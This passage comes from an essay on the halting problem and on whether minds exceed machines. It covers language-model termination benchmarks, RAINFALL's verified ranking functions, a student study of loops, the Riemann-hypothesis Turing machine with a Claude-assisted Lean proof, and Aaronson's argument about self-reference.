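| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.5% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 47.5% |

GPT-OSS 120B caught every program that could run forever, but it raised a false alarm on almost a quarter of the others. Mistral Large 3 raised none and missed more than half of the endless programs, including this one:

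```
x = any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295
while x is not 0:
    x = x - 2
```

In C, a number of this type that drops below zero wraps round to the top of its range, so 1 − 2 gives 4,294,967,295. If x starts odd, it therefore stays odd and never equals 0. The same invariant settled the question for the loop that stops when x reaches 100. Mistral Large 3 mentioned the wrapping but concluded that x must eventually reach zero.

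Across all 14 models, Bayer and colleagues counted 136 cases in which a model wrongly judged that a program always terminates, and they used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort these mistakes by type. In 66 of them, the model had found some inputs on which the program stops and answered as if it stopped on every input. These models seem to have misread the question more than the code, so a clearer prompt might prevent some of these mistakes.

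RAINFALL avoids the gap between verdicts and proofs because software checks each ranking function that its language model proposes. Li and colleagues give the example of a loop that subtracts y from x and adds 1 to y. The model may propose −y as the first quantity and x − 2 as the second, which takes over once the first is negative. The checker then returns the counterexample in which x and y are both 1, where the loop still makes a pass although both quantities are already negative. The model replaces x − 2 with x, and the proof succeeds.

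RAINFALL proved 302 of its 333 programs on the first attempt and the other 31 after such corrections. On the 170 programs that Li and colleagues used to compare models, GPT-5.5 proved 163, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 160, so the choice among these three made little difference. But some help from a strong model seems necessary, since a much smaller model that PROTON's developers trained for the task proved only 15 of the 358 by itself.

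Another test, from November 2026, required only rule-following. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, had four models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, work through 116 randomly generated Turing machines step by step in text. Accuracy was lower on machines with more transitions, and some models did notably better than others. The models made mistakes, as a person following the rules by hand might. These mistakes are little evidence about the limits of machines, because a few lines of ordinary code simulate a Turing machine without error.

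### Tests of people

There is far less evidence about people, and most of it concerns beginners. In *An Exploratory Study of Students' Mastery of Iteration in the High School*, Scapin and Mirolo (2020) gave three short problems to 164 students, most of them 15 to 17 years old and just learning about loops.

One problem came close to a halting question. The students read a program that checks whether two numbers have a common divisor, and had to work out how many times its loop repeats for 15 and 44. The options were 0, 1, 2, 3, "4 or more" and "the loop never ends". About 60% correctly chose 3, and nine students (5.5%) chose "the loop never ends".

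Another problem asked for the condition under which a loop should continue, and only 38% of students got it right. Slightly fewer, also 38% when rounded, chose the exact opposite. Scapin and Mirolo suspect that some of them confused the condition for continuing with the condition for stopping. Among the students who had traced the first program correctly, 77% made a serious mistake on one of the other two problems. They could trace a run but apparently didn't think to check their guesses that way.

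This test had students trace one program, which stops after three passes. The program has no endless loop, so the results don't show how often students would miss one. The students also don't represent experienced programmers, let alone the idealised mathematician of the philosophical argument.

No study seems to have given people and machines the same programs and asked both which ones stop. The closest is Sultan's experiment, in which annotators worked through 40 programs. The annotators always agreed with one another, and the models sometimes disagreed with them. But the annotators' answers were the standard, so the experiment could not detect an error they all shared. The programs were also kept short so that the annotators' work would be reliable. A fair comparison would need programmers working under a time limit and an answer key from a third source, such as proofs checked by software.

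Even that comparison would be limited, because a test with an answer key can contain only programs that somebody has already shown to halt or run forever. If a program has resisted every known method, nobody can mark an answer about it until somebody solves it, as happened with a famous one in November 2026.

### A machine for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, is usually stated as a claim about the zeros of a function of complex numbers, which doesn't look like something a simple program could test. But in 1976 Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson published an equivalent statement that needs only whole numbers and fractions. A program can check it for one n after another:

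```
n = 1
repeat:
    D = 1
    for each m from 1 to n - 1:
        multiply D by the smallest number that 1, 2, ..., m all divide
    S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/D
    if (S - n*n/2) squared is not less than 36*n*n*n: stop
    n = n + 1
```

The smallest number that 1, 2, ..., m all divide increases only when m is a prime or a power of a prime, so its size depends on how many primes and prime powers there are up to m. Its natural logarithm is close to m. The logarithm of D is therefore close to 1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1), or roughly n²/2, and the sum S is close to the logarithm of D. So the difference between S and n²/2 measures how far the primes are from being evenly distributed. If the hypothesis is true, this difference is always less than 6n^1.5, the square root of 36n³. If it is false, the difference reaches or exceeds that bound for some n, and the program stops.

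| n | D | S (rounded) | n²/2 | Difference squared | 36n³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144 | 5.55 | 12.5 | 48 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 460,886,630,400,000 | 34.34 | 50 | 245 | 36,000 |

The program matters because it turns the Riemann hypothesis into a halting question. It was not written to be run, and for n = 10 it already has to add more than 460 trillion fractions, but a Turing machine can carry out every step. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a machine with 5,372 states that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson later reduced the number of states to 744.

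On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day after several independent checks. The checks were a sensible precaution because Lean's kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own computer checks also confirmed a much shorter version of 76,000 lines.

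So the 744-state machine never halts. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years to settle the question behind it, and many would have said it required deep human insight. Claude, a program running on ordinary computers, supplied a large part of the solution, which challenges the view that algorithms can't contribute insight of this order.

In principle, a blind search through Lean proofs would have found this one, just as a blind search through Coq proofs would have found the proof for Skelet #17. But before November, nobody could be sure that a proof existed.

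*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A follower of Penrose could credit the decisive ideas to Alpöge and treat Claude as a very capable assistant. The Lean text can't settle this, because it records which steps are valid but not who thought of them. Separating the two contributions would take a detailed record of the work, or a problem of similar depth that an AI system solved with no guidance.

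The proof also settles the example Koellner used against Lucas in 2018 by showing that Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis is consistent. People learned this from the proof, which software has checked line by line, and nobody worked it out by looking at the axioms.

### Self-reference and language models

Both sides of the older debate expected self-reference to settle it. Hofstadter thought intelligence arises from "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent itself. Penrose thought Gödel's theorem, which relies on a sentence that refers to itself, points to something no computer can capture. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, argues that the success of language models counts against both views.

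His evidence is how engineers build these systems. He writes that by September 2026 AI systems outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had needed to build self-reference into the networks, hardware or training. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss practically everything. In his view, the idea that turned out to be right was that intelligence is largely prediction, which amounts to compressing data.

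Aaronson compares this with the design of computers. Even if its designers didn't plan for self-reference, any general-purpose programming language lets a program work on its own text, which is all that the program D requires. He adds that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic prove that something can't exist, such as an algorithm for the halting problem, and don't show how to build anything. He leaves open whether self-reference, or even Penrose's physics, has something to do with consciousness.

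The argument is strongest against the claim that engineers had to design self-reference into the machines. It is weaker against Lucas, who could accept that machines talk brilliantly about themselves and still insist that each one has a Gödel sentence it can't prove. Aaronson also concedes that a follower of Hofstadter could say that strange loops emerge in the models during training, though he doubts that anyone who hadn't read Hofstadter would find this description useful.

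The first reader to comment, Alexis Hunt, accepted his conclusion but disputed some of the steps. Hunt regards developers' use of models to supervise the training of other models as a limited, external kind of introspection. Hunt was also not convinced that the models are unable to examine their own reasoning. It is hard to tell, because a model can easily make up a plausible account of what it did, but Hunt asked how people can be confident that they don't do the same. If they do, a mathematician's report of just seeing that a program never halts is weak evidence of how the mathematician reached the answer.
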